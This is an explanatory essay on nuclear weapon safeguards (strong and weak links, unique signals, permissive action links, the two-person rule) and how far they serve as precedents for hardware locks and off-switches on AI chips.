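# Nuclear weapon strong links, permissive action links and the two-person rule as models for constraints on AI

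## How nuclear weapons are made safe against accidents

Nuclear surety is the combined safety, security and control of nuclear weapons. Devices inside American warheads provide part of it. Strong links and weak links keep a warhead from detonating by accident in a crash or fire. Permissive action links (PALs) are coded locks that keep anyone without the right code from arming it. The two-person rule, which bars anyone from reaching or operating a weapon alone, backs up the hardware. These safeguards are all still in force under the U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order last updated in August 2026. Some writers on AI governance now cite the safeguards as precedents for building limits into AI hardware instead of relying on people to obey rules.

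A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and never detonate otherwise. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, call this "always/never". The two requirements conflict because every switch that prevents an accidental detonation can also break and stop the weapon from working when ordered. Weaver, a Sandia engineer, recounts in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that the Army objected for this reason when Sandia proposed extra switches for missile warheads in the late 1950s.

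Two broad kinds of constraint can meet the "never" half. A procedural constraint holds only as long as people, or software acting for them, follow a rule. A physically enforced constraint holds because of how a device is built, whether or not anyone follows the rules. Safety engineers in other industries make finer distinctions. The slides *Other Approaches to Safety* rank inherent safety first, then passive devices, then active ones, with procedures last.

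With the earliest American bombs, crews kept the capsule of nuclear material apart from the rest of the bomb until shortly before use. Because of this separation, there was no danger of a nuclear explosion when a bomber crashed near Albuquerque in 1950, according to *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998). The protection still depended on crews keeping the capsule out. In the late 1950s, the "sealed-pit" design put the nuclear material permanently inside the weapon. This made weapons quicker to use, but safety then depended on switches and careful handling instead of separation.

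Sandia's engineers wanted devices, which they nicknamed "goofproofers", that would complete the arming circuit only after sensing a real launch or drop. Air Force officers objected that they had no "goof off" personnel, according to a Sandia history that the National Security Archive (2022) obtained.

### Goldsboro and the 1968 criteria

On 24 January 1961, the right wing of a B-52 failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each fell out as the aircraft broke up. The breakup pulled out the first bomb's safing pins, a step normally left to the crew. Its parachute opened, its battery came on, and it ran through its normal arming steps until a single arm/safe switch, set to "safe", stopped it. The second bomb fell without a parachute. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also damaged the contacts the weapon needed to fire. Both sequences come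 from a Sandia analysis published in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer who reviewed the Goldsboro accident in 1969, did not consider it a success, even though the switch on the first bomb had worked as designed. Three of the four safety mechanisms had failed, and the fourth was a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch". Jones noted that shorted wires or human error had left that kind of switch enabled on other flights. Donnell (2011) draws a more general lesson in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, which is that an accident can mimic a mission. A bomb that falls by mistake goes through much the same motion and air pressure as one that a crew drops on purpose, so a device that senses the fall cannot distinguish between the two.

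In 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, set numerical limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation. Before the crew sends the signal that readies a weapon, that chance must not exceed 1 in 10⁹ over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or 1 in 10⁶ per accident in an abnormal environment, meaning conditions the weapon is not meant to work in, such as fire, crash, crushing or lightning. Setting the second limit per accident settled a dispute over how to calculate the risk. Some agencies had been multiplying in the probability that a crash would happen at all, which makes almost any weapon look safe. Walske's rule assumes that the crash has already happened. Weaver described essentially the same standards as still in use nearly half a century later.

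### A fire, step by step

Sandia's answer rests on three principles: isolation, incompatibility and inoperability. They are easiest to see in a fire.

If a bomber carrying a modern nuclear weapon crashes and its fuel burns, the fire can strip the insulation from cables in the aircraft and in the outer parts of the weapon, so that bare wires touch. Some of these wires carry the aircraft's 28-volt supply, which on many older weapons was enough to drive the safety switch to "armed". In the modern weapon, the parts needed for detonation sit inside an exclusion region, an enclosed part of the weapon that keeps out unintended energy. The region's wall blocks stray current, a form of protection called isolation.

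Completely sealing the exclusion region would make the weapon safe but unusable, because energy has to enter the region when the president orders the weapon's use. Designers therefore leave an opening and fit it with a strong link, a rugged device that blocks energy until it receives the right signal. In Sandia Lab News' *Stronglinks*, the engineering manager Marcus Craig compared the arrangement to a vault whose doors are shutters inside the weapon. The shutters are mechanical because mechanical parts behave more predictably in an accident.

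The stray 28 volts may well reach the strong link and may even jerk its motor. But the strong link opens only when it receives its unique signal, a fixed sequence of events that an accident, such as a fire burning through live cables, is very unlikely to produce. Sandia calls this principle incompatibility.

A hot enough fire will destroy any barrier, or the strong link itself. Inoperability means that the weapon can no longer detonate by the time this happens. The weapon contains a weak link, a part needed for detonation that is designed to fail permanently before the strong link or barrier does. Often this is the capacitor that stores the energy for the detonators. Designers make it from materials with a fairly low melting point, so in a jet-fuel fire it melts while the barrier is still intact. The barrier may melt later, but without the capacitor the weapon can't fire its detonators.

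The scheme works only if the weak link fails before the strong link, which requires both to be exposed to the same fire. Plummer and Greenwood admit that in the first generation of strong links the capacitor was not always close by, and that a local hot spot could defeat the strong link first. A later type from Lawrence Livermore, one of the two laboratories that design the nuclear parts, addressed this problem. Its strong link holds a small explosive pellet out of line between the detonator and the main charge, and the pellet is also the weak link, so the two links are in the same place.

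### Why Sandia stopped predicting charred circuits

Analysts used to calculate what each part of a weapon would do in an accident. They assumed that a short circuit to ground would disable the weapon and that soldered joints would melt and break the circuit, and they built large tables of probabilities on those assumptions. Plummer and Greenwood call this a "fatal flaw" because the assumptions had no technical basis. A short to ground, for example, might only spread the damage.

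Around 1968 a new safety department at Sandia began burning and crushing real weapon components, and the results surprised even the testers. Circuit boards short-circuited to points they should never have connected to, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. The department displayed the wreckage to visitors in a "burned board room". Some senior defense officials took the briefing as an attack on how they ran the stockpile, and the refit of older weapons went slowly.

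Mueller, Spray and Cooper (1992), in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, explain why better testing would not have fixed the old method. How a weapon's ordinary wiring behaves in a fire is "unknown and unknowable", but not random. The order of the wires in a cable, the layout of a circuit board and the choice of materials all make some outcomes more likely than others, and nobody knows which. An analyst who treats the damage as a series of coin flips could therefore be wrong by a huge factor. Testing every cable for every kind of accident would cost too much, and each modification would mean repeating the tests.

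Their solution was to limit the parts that must respond predictably and safely in an accident to the strong link and the device where the signal originates. Everything in between, including wires, connectors and computers, can fail in any way, provided that it never stores the signal.

### The mathematics of the unique signal

A unique signal is a sequence of two kinds of events, A and B, for example short and long pulses. In a typical strong link, a set of steel teeth encodes the correct order. Each correct event moves the mechanism forward one step. In most designs, one wrong event locks it in the safe position, and no later input can free it. Mueller and colleagues compare this to a maze in which every step is a choice between two directions and turning back is impossible.

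The standard length is 24 events, which allows about 17 million different sequences. The chance that an accident produces the right one depends on the pattern and on any bias in the damaged wiring. If the pattern is 23 As followed by a single B, and A and B are equally likely each time, the chance is (1/2)²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If the damaged wiring instead produces A 23 times in 24, the chance of opening the strong link rises to (23/24)²³ × (1/24), or about 0.016, which is some 260,000 times higher.

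The remedy is a pattern that no simple bias makes more likely. If the pattern has twelve As and twelve Bs, a source that favors either letter is less likely to produce it by accident than one that favors neither. Equal numbers are not enough, because a live wire swinging between two contacts would easily produce ABABAB…, which also has twelve of each. The designers therefore balance the neighboring pairs as well. In the example that Mueller and colleagues give, the 23 pairs in the 24-event sequence are six AA, six AB, five BA and six BB.

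They then look for the worst possible accident, allowing any bias at all in how one event leads to the next. The worst bias turns out to be the one that matches the pattern's own frequencies. After an A, that means even odds. After a B, it means 5 in 11 for an A and 6 in 11 for a B. The chance of the whole pattern is then

(6/12)⁶ × (6/12)⁶ × (5/11)⁵ × (6/11)⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁷

which is barely more than 23 fair coin flips would give. For ABABAB… the same formula gives 1.

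The formula's inventors acknowledge that it covers only accidents in which each event depends on the one just before. The sequence ABBAABBA… passes easily, even though it has an obvious rhythm that a machine might produce by accident. So the designers add rules of thumb: no more than four of the same letter in a row, no repeating cycle, and as few repeated strings as possible. Cooper (2002), in *Mathematical Aspects of Unique Signal Assessment*, makes a rough allowance for subtler kinds of dependence, which raises the upper end of the range to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. That is a big increase, but each strong link with its surrounding protection only has to reach about 10⁻³, and the designers chose 24 events partly to leave this kind of margin.

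Lock-up matters as much as the pattern. Without it, a faulty circuit could keep running through sequences for as long as the power lasted. The MC2969, the first strong link for signals from the crew, had to allow resetting for operational reasons, so its designers assumed that a fault could cycle the switch at its top speed for 30 days, and they used a pattern of 47 events.

### Keeping the signal out of the system

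All of these odds apply only if an accident has to create the signal from nothing. If a copy is stored in a computer's memory somewhere on the aircraft, a single misdirected instruction could send the whole signal. Mueller and colleagues therefore require everything between the operator and the strong link to carry one event at a time, treat every event the same way, and store no information about the pattern. To check the last requirement, they ask what would have to change if the weapon used a different pattern. Any part that would need changing contains some of the signal.

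The pattern is stored on a separate object, such as a memory key or a cassette, which the operator physically inserts when the signal is needed. Training uses a different, deliberately crude pattern in case a component stores a copy. Unique signals are usually unclassified because they guard against accidents such as fires, while the coded locks keep out unauthorized people.

Designing for convenience can easily undo these safeguards. Some designers wanted crews to enter the MC2969's signal on a keyboard that was already in the cockpit. Because nobody can reliably type 47 events, they had the operator type eight hexadecimal digits, one for the length of each of the pattern's eight runs of identical letters. A circuit further down the line expanded the digits into the 47 events.

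Eight hexadecimal digits allow 16⁸ combinations, about 4.3 billion, while 47 events allow 2⁴⁷, about 141 trillion. The keyboard can therefore produce at most one in 32,768 of the possible sequences, and only about 2 percent of the eight-digit entries even produce 47 events. The excluded sequences were useful because nearly all of them would have locked the strong link. An accident that might have sent ABABAB… and locked the device at once can no longer do so through this circuit. The expanding circuit also contains the arrangement of the runs, so part of the signal is stored permanently in the system, often close to the weapon.

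The keyboard's defenders calculated the probability of an accidental entry as (1/16)⁸, or 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Cooper counted only the seven keys that the code uses, assumed a mild tendency for one key to follow another, and got 3.7 × 10⁻³. The worst-case formula gives 1/2 × 1/2, or one in four, because only one key in the code is ever followed by two different keys. None of these numbers is a measurement, but changing the assumptions moves the answer by seven to nine orders of magnitude, so the original calculation was not evidence of safety.

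A status light can create a similar risk. Some systems sent back a single bit to show the crew that the correct pattern had arrived. Cooper pointed out that if a fault kept generating patterns, that bit could cause it to keep the correct one. In his model, which assumes that the accident has already created this feedback connection, the fault is practically certain to produce and keep the correct pattern within a month.

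### Why there are two strong links

A strong link is more likely to fail than the 10⁻⁷ odds of its unique signal suggest, because a crash could crush the mechanism or current could bypass it. Cooper recounts that Sandia's engineers judged 1 in 10⁶ unachievable for any single device. They settled on two separate safety subsystems, each with its own strong link and its own signal, and each trusted to about 1 in 1,000. Multiplied together, these give 1 in 10⁶, the figure Walske had asked for.

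Multiplying the failure probabilities works only if the subsystems fail independently. In a common-mode failure, one cause defeats several safeguards at once. Suppose, for illustration, that each strong link fails in one accident in 1,000 and that 5 percent of those failures come from a cause the two share. The shared cause alone then defeats both links in 0.05 × 10⁻³, or 5 × 10⁻⁵, of accidents. Independent double failures add only about 10⁻⁶, so the joint risk is about fifty times what the criteria allow. Even if only one failure in a thousand had a shared cause, the joint risk would still be twice the limit. Finding the shared cause therefore helps much more than making either strong link somewhat tougher.

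This is why designers work hard to make the two strong links different from each other. The signals that open them must have as little in common as possible, even with the As and Bs swapped. In many weapons, the crew sends the signal that opens one strong link, and the weapon's flight triggers the signal that opens the other. The W76-1 submarine warhead has one electrical and one magnetic shutter. Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, also lists different materials, physical separation and different design teams. However, space inside a warhead is tight, and Plummer and Greenwood concede that designers do not always manage to give each strong link its own independent weak link.

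Nobody has measured the 1 in 10⁶ probability, and nobody could. Brewer notes that about 700 tests without a failure would give only 50 percent confidence that one subsystem meets 1 in 1,000, and only for one set of conditions. The accident record can't confirm the figure either. American weapons went through 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980 without a nuclear detonation, but most of those came before the first strong links. Even if all 32 counted as evidence, they would rule out only a risk above roughly 9 percent per accident (at 95 percent confidence).

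Brewer writes that safety is "asserted" on the strength of basic physics, limited testing, quality control and expert judgment. Since 1968, a separate department at Sandia, with its own funding and managers, has been responsible for challenging those assertions. The strong link is a physically enforced constraint, but the claim that two of them will not fail together still depends on people doing that work honestly.

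## Permissive action links and the two-person rule

A PAL guards against unauthorized use, so its code has to stay secret. Anyone who had the code could unlock the weapon, however well the lock was built. The unique signal that operates a strong link can be public, because strong links guard against accidents. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin describes the unique signal as "a safety system, not a security system" in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004).

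The odds of a successful attack are much harder to calculate than the odds of an accident because an intruder, unlike a fire, can learn from a failed attempt or persuade somebody to hand over the code. The numerical safety criteria in the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) all concern accidents and malfunctions. The department claims only that PALs "delay" deliberate unauthorized acts. PALs are a form of use control, which covers measures that permit authorized use of a weapon and prevent or delay unauthorized use. The department's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) uses "prevent" to mean making an event less likely, with no guarantee that it won't happen.

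### Kennedy's order of 1962

Around 1960, American inspectors at a German airfield found an aircraft on alert with American nuclear weapons loaded and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the inspectors asked how he would stop an unauthorized takeoff, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

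On 29 May 1962 Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, sent Kennedy a memorandum on fitting locks to such weapons. It survives together with Kennedy's order in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). Wiesner listed four possible objectives, each technically harder than the last:

1. Protect weapons against a single disturbed individual.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
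3. Keep American or allied forces from using weapons without authority in a crisis or in battle.
4. Make a weapon useless to an organized group or a foreign power that seizes it.

Wiesner thought that existing safeguards gave some protection against a disturbed individual. Making a seized weapon useless would take further development, because the weapon would have to destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock. He reviewed the equipment that was nearly ready and worked out how quickly the government could install it, without choosing among the objectives.

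For bombs and longer-range missiles, the Atomic Energy Commission recommended an electromechanical lock that opened with a preset number. On bombs that couldn't easily take this lock, a mechanical combination lock would cover the socket for the arming plug, and the plugs would be kept in self-destruct safes. The commission had no specific hardware for the Davy Crockett, a very small battlefield weapon. Wiesner expected the locks to give "probably decisive" protection against a disturbed individual and to deter troops from using weapons on their own initiative.

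He offered Kennedy five programs. The smallest covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert. The largest covered every weapon committed to NATO, including those for carrier aircraft in European waters, and would cost about $23 million. Kennedy chose the largest on 6 June. His order applied to both American and allied forces in NATO, but not to the long-range missiles in silos in the United States.

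### From combination locks to twelve-digit codes

Published descriptions divide the locks into the following types.

| Lock | Code | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 3 to 5 digits | Set by hand; some versions let two people each hold half of the combination |
| Category A | 4 digits | For missile warheads; the crew enters the code with a portable device |
| Category B | 4 digits | For bombs; the crew can operate it from the cockpit, and later versions limit the number of tries |
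| Category C | 6 digits | Limits the number of tries; possibly just a later version of Category B |
| Category D | 6 digits | Accepts several codes, so one message can unlock a chosen group of weapons; other codes are for training or for disabling the weapon |
| Category F | 12 digits | Disables the weapon after too many wrong codes |

Longer codes help, but much of their value depends on the limit on tries. Suppose a lock with a six-digit code allows ten tries. Someone guessing at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of opening it. With twelve digits, the chance falls to 1 in 100 billion. Without a limit, random guessing would eventually open either lock.

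Weapons with Category D and F locks partly meet Wiesner's fourth objective. Entering too many wrong codes or trying to bypass the lock disables the weapon until the weapons plant rebuilds it. Some weapons also have an active protection system, which damages or destroys critical parts when it detects an attempt to reach them. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, this system needs no human action, unlike the separate command disablement system, which a person has to trigger. Neither system is on every weapon.

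### Why the locks took so long to arrive

The armed forces resisted PALs. Bellovin gives two reasons: officers resented the idea that their own government didn't trust them, and they feared that a lock would make weapons less reliable. The second reason is another example of the "always/never" conflict. Wiesner thought the equipment was too simple to cause many malfunctions, but he acknowledged that a weapon would not work if its number never arrived from headquarters, which he called "a communication and management problem".

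In *When your security is too secure*, Bellovin (2025) writes that senior generals considered Kennedy too young, too inexperienced and too liberal, and took his order as an insult to the military. He thinks they misread it, because it came mainly from worries about host countries and about Warsaw Pact troops overrunning a base. The generals changed their minds when they saw that the locks let them move short-range weapons close to the front with less risk that the Soviets would capture and use them.

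Even so, installation was slow. In the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), officials put off deciding on locks for Minuteman, the main long-range missile based in the United States, until they had a feasibility report. In 1974, some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no PAL. According to Bellovin, half of the PALs were still mechanical combination locks in 1981, nearly twenty years after Kennedy's order.

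The Navy had reasonable grounds for doing without PALs at sea for decades. Submarines are hard to capture, and no foreign troops have custody of their weapons. It is also hard to send a code to a submerged submarine, because the radio signals that reach it can carry as little as one bit a minute. The Navy relied on its crews instead. Launching a missile took several keys, announcements over the public address system and the participation of most of the people on board. A whole crew is harder to corrupt than one officer, but relying on the crew is still a procedural constraint. The Soviet Union also relied on people, dividing control among the military, the KGB and a political officer.

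By 1997 the U.S. Navy had added a use-control system to its submarine missiles. Crews now need an authorization code from outside to launch.

### The two-person rule

PALs keep out people who don't have the code, while the two-person rule covers people who are authorized to be near the weapon. Under the Department of Defense manual, at least two authorized people "must be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon", or with certain components that each service designates, unless a specific safety rule makes an exception. Both must be able to spot a wrong or unauthorized step in the task and understand the safety and security requirements that apply to it.

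The U.S. Air Force calls the two-person rule the two-person concept. *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) also requires team members to be screened for reliability, trained and assigned to the task. Any opportunity for a lone person to tamper with a weapon counts as a violation, even if no tampering occurs. People with access to the classified information on how to bypass a weapon's protections may not join a team that could reach a weapon. In *Nuclear Surety*, the Department of Defense describes the rule as the most important part of "procedural security".

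Two other safeguards also divide control between people, but they work even when nobody is watching. One is split knowledge, where nobody has enough information to act alone. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023), no individual may have access to a combination of codes and coding devices that would reveal how to enable or launch a weapon. The ban also covers each courier team and each installation team as a whole, so teammates who conspire still lack part of the information. The other safeguard is a vault with two locks, which stays shut when unattended if no one person can open both.

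The other is the two-key launch, in which the hardware requires a second person. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains that the keys in a Minuteman launch control center are too far apart for one person to turn both in time. The two officers must turn their keys and several switches at the same moment, which sends a single "launch vote" to the missile. *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force account by Wiese, reports that a launch requires votes from two separate crews. If only one crew votes, a timer gives the other crews at least 30 minutes to notice and block the command. The keys alone were a weaker barrier than they looked. Bellovin has read that launch officers routinely worked out how one person could turn both.

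All of these arrangements depend on the people involved not failing together. For example, both officers must authenticate a launch order before acting on it, but a forgery good enough to fool one would probably fool the other. That would be a common-mode failure, like a single crash that defeats two strong links.

The two-person rule also has deliberate exceptions. The Air Force allows deviations in an emergency that threatens people or the security of a weapon. Its rules also provide for single-seat aircraft carrying nuclear weapons, whose pilots fly alone.

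The biggest gap is at the top, where the president is the "sole authority" for using American nuclear weapons under the Department of Defense instruction of 2024. Officers further down check that the order is genuine, but nobody has to agree that it is wise. Some descriptions of the chain of command imply that the secretary of defense must pass the order on. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who writes the blog Nuclear Secrecy, asked about this in an exchange with Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer turned scholar of nuclear command. Blair insisted that the secretary was completely dispensable, though Wellerstein was uneasy about taking his word for it.

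### The eight zeros

Even with a PAL on every weapon, the government could still have to trust the American officer guarding it in the field. Wiesner told Kennedy in his memorandum that the military could keep the numbers for the locks at any level of command, and that this officer could hold them if necessary. He meant to reassure Kennedy that the weapon would then be as ready for use as before.

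Blair believed that something similar happened with Minuteman. He served as a launch officer in the early to mid-1970s, when the missiles already had coded locks. Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, wrote that Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the missiles, had set all the locks to 00000000 so that they could not delay a wartime launch. Crews had to check, as part of their launch checklist, that nobody had dialed in any digit other than zero. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, believed he had personally made sure the locks were in place. When Blair told him about the zeros, McNamara said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

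In January 2014 the military wrote to Congress that eight zeros had "never been used to enable a MM ICBM" (a Minuteman missile), according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). candlerblog's *The Truths Behind 'Dr. Strangelove'* (2014) quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser, who had more than one source for a related claim, that SAC used the same launch code throughout the Minuteman force.

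Blair (2015) replied with Air Force documents. A 1973 technical manual has the code switches set to 00000000 "under normal conditions", and the launch checklist has no step for entering anything else. A crew member turned a switch to enable the missiles. The March 1978 manual has a step for entering an unlock code. SAC's official history for 1977 explains the change. SAC removed the enabling code from the launch control centers and installed new panels that needed a code from the launch order.

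Blair's argument is stronger. The denial might be literally true if the zeros were only the panel's resting position and the equipment supplied the real code when the crew turned the switch. But even then, the crew needed no code from outside, since SAC's history confirms that the enabling code was in the launch control center until the 1977 change. The code's location matters for security because a random eight-digit number taped to the panel would have protected the missiles no better than eight zeros.

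The reason for the change is less clear. In 2004 Blair described his own campaign, which included letters to the Air Force and an article on terrorism, and then noted that the locks were activated in 1977. Bellovin also credits Blair with alerting Congress. According to the SAC history, however, SAC wanted to let one of the two crew members sleep on duty. Blair says crews had been sleeping anyway, in violation of the two-person rule. With only one officer awake, SAC needed hardware to replace some of the second officer's oversight.

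Current Air Force rules still allow one crew member at a time to sleep. Both must be awake in riskier situations, such as when code values are in the panel, when the seals on certain equipment are in doubt or, with narrow exceptions, when a visitor is in the room.

Bellovin accepts the story of the eight zeros and adds that the Minuteman locks were a safeguard against launch crews, not senior officers, who had access to the code numbers. This is a serious limit, because a lock can't restrain a commander who has its code, and senior officers were also a worry. In his earlier slides, Bellovin quotes a general who had served under Thomas Power, the head of SAC, and used to worry that Power "was not stable".

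### Who holds the code

The lock on a modern weapon is a physical constraint, but control of the code still depends on people following procedures. The National Security Agency and U.S. Strategic Command supply the Minuteman codes, and two-person teams must control any device that contains them in readable form. Changing the codes used to require opening the missile sites, a job that could take up to 20 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Minot Airmen Update ICBM Launch Codes*. MilitarySpot's *ICBM Launch Codes Changed Remotely* (2024) reported that the Air Force completed its first remote code change across the whole missile force in 2024.

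People do break these procedures. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force had punished three officers and sanctioned six more over an incident involving launch codes. The codes were out of date and had stayed in locked containers. In a related case, investigators were looking into whether two officers had taken classified launch components home. Blair cites nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013. That total covers many kinds of problems, including equipment failures, but some of the incidents were deliberate violations of safety rules.

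Presidents have also lost possession of the cards they carry. These cards hold authorization codes, which prove that an order is genuine, not PAL codes. Jimmy Carter's card once went to the dry cleaner's with his clothes, and the FBI took Ronald Reagan's by accident after he was shot.

Presidents have also delegated some authority to use nuclear weapons, in case an attack on Washington kills the leadership. Delegation is useful only if the people who would need the PAL codes can get them, so somebody has to decide how many places will hold copies. If there are too few, an attack could destroy them all and leave the weapons locked, but each extra copy is one more that somebody could steal or misuse. The officials who designed the American system gave high priority to keeping the weapons usable after an attack.

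## Locks and shared keys for AI chips and models

Most writers who compare AI with nuclear weapons focus on treaties and inspections rather than locks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a systematic review, includes "arms control", "IAEA" and "nonproliferation" among its search terms. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) uses a nuclear inspection agency and a nuclear treaty as models for governing AI.

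Explicit appeals to PALs are rarer. The main one is in a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues on governing AI through computing power. They suggested dividing the "start switch" for very large training runs among parties such as regulators, auditors or an international body. Chips would begin a job only after every party had signed it cryptographically. They cited PALs as a precedent, but called the idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, takes the precedent from them and calls for multilateral approval of any enforcement through chips.

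One person who has the code can open most PALs. The requirement for a second person comes from the two-person rule, split knowledge and two-key launch. Sastry and colleagues confuse these safeguards when they describe PALs as locks that several authorized people must open together. The American system has no real equivalent of a lock that opens only when several independent institutions agree, because the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

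Other proposals resemble PALs but don't use them as a precedent. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, bases the case on chip theft and the danger that AI risks could change suddenly. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, base theirs on rival states' inability to verify each other's promises. These designs have to be judged on their own merits, not on the nuclear comparison.

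### How a chip lock would work

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into an AI chip that reports or limits how the chip is used. Petrie's version is an off-switch that works by default, so the chip stops unless somebody keeps renewing its permission:

1. When the chip powers on, its usage allowance is zero and it can do no useful work.
2. The chip generates a long random number and sends it, probably through its owner, to whoever issues licences.
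3. The issuer signs that number with a private key. The signed number is the licence.
4. The chip checks the signature against a public key wired into its circuits. If the signature is valid, the allowance goes up by a set amount.
5. Every operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero the chip stops until a new licence arrives.

Petrie chose this arrangement because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in a shielded room with no internet connection.

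Each of these licences works only once, whereas a PAL code keeps working until someone changes it. The random number is 128 bits long, so it will practically never repeat, and a recorded licence can't be reused later. Petrie puts the chance of a match with any earlier licence at about 10⁻²⁵, though his stated inputs (a thousand circuits on each of a million chips, two licences a day, five years) give about 10⁻²⁶. The chip also holds no secret, so an attacker can't steal a code by taking it apart.

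Each chip would contain thousands of these checking circuits, and every circuit would also do a small job that the chip can't run without, such as routing data. One circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would need 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

Thousands of identical circuits would share any design flaw, the same kind of common-mode failure that worried the designers of strong links. Petrie proposes a similar remedy to theirs: each chip would mix several independently designed circuits, which would use different cryptography or, in some cases, none. A stolen signing key could also compromise every chip that relies on it, so he would give different batches of chips different keys and require several parties to cooperate to use a key.

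Petrie and colleagues also propose a lock around the chip, in the form of a tamper-proof enclosure. It would hold the chip, its memory and a second processor, called the "guarantee processor", that handles everything going in or out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would wipe the secret keys inside and could also blow microscopic fuses to permanently disable the chip. Some nuclear weapons have a similar active protection system. The guarantee processor could require a licence only for certain jobs, such as training runs above a given size. It could also block the chip unless the owner installed an update about every three months. Whoever approves the updates would control the rules, and that could be anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

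A lock can also slow a chip without stopping it. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) restricted parts of a chip's memory system while the chip ran calculations typical of language models. Cutting one measure of the chip's shared cache, a store of fast memory, to an eighth reduced performance by 80 percent when the model was reading a prompt but barely affected it when the model was writing an answer. Making the cache eight times slower to respond mainly slowed the writing of answers instead. An operator could therefore choose which kind of work to slow.

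### What exists and what is only designed

The basic technology for locking AI chips is already in everyday use. According to CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, hardware in the iPhone stops people from installing unauthorized applications, and Google uses hardware to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. Nvidia's AI training chips already contain secure cryptographic modules, according to an earlier CNAS (2024) page. The iPhone is the most relevant example because its lock restrains the phone's owner. But Apple both sells the phone and controls the lock, whereas an AI chip license might have to satisfy governments that distrust the manufacturer and each other.

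The licences themselves are at a much earlier stage. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) presents them as a future option for governments and developers. Petrie's off-switch exists only as a design. Ma and Forzani ran their throttle in a simulator of an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, and report that enforcement mechanisms are still largely policy proposals. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their enclosure and processor is feasible, though they expect early versions to compromise on security.

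### The argument from PALs

PALs support the case for locking AI chips only if four things are true:

1. Dangerous uses of AI need scarce hardware that governments can count.
2. Nobody can remove the lock and still have a working chip.
3. The right parties hold the keys.
4. A locked chip is harmless.

For a nuclear weapon with a modern PAL, all four are roughly true. For AI chips, each has problems.

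Belfield makes a good case that AI chips are easier to control at the source than nuclear equipment. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. The biggest training runs also need enormous, visible data centers.

Even with only a few manufacturers to watch, a government may not know where the chips went. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months before the U.S. Department of Justice broke it up. Chips already sold have no lock of this kind. Petrie admits that new hardware takes years to design and make, and longer still to replace the chips people already own. The PAL program had the same problem with a far smaller and better-guarded stockpile. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled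 Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose that countries register their older chips while intelligence agencies look for hidden ones. That is sensible, but it is a procedural constraint, and the lock would depend on it for years.

Running a finished model is harder to control than training one because it takes far less hardware. Gomes cites an estimate that the cost of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. People now run smaller models on consumer computers. Aarne and Petrie concede that small amounts of unregistered computing power would escape their system, but they argue that the most powerful models cause most of the international risk and still need many chips.

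This is a fair reply as long as only the newest and largest models have the most dangerous abilities. Sastry and colleagues point out that any fixed level of ability gets cheaper to reach every year, even while the most advanced models get more expensive. A chip lock might therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability but couldn't prevent it indefinitely. Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training across many sites.

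An AI chip needs a lock that nobody can remove. Guards protect a nuclear weapon, but the chip might spend years in the attacker's own building. The attacker can also buy spare chips and destroy them while practicing how to remove the lock.

Petrie wants to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, because a handful of unlocked chips matters little. If each chip had 10,000 checking circuits and an attacker had to disable more than half of them, unlocking 10,000 chips would take over 50 million separate edits. The circuits are also smaller than most editing tools can resolve, and a mistake would damage the chip.

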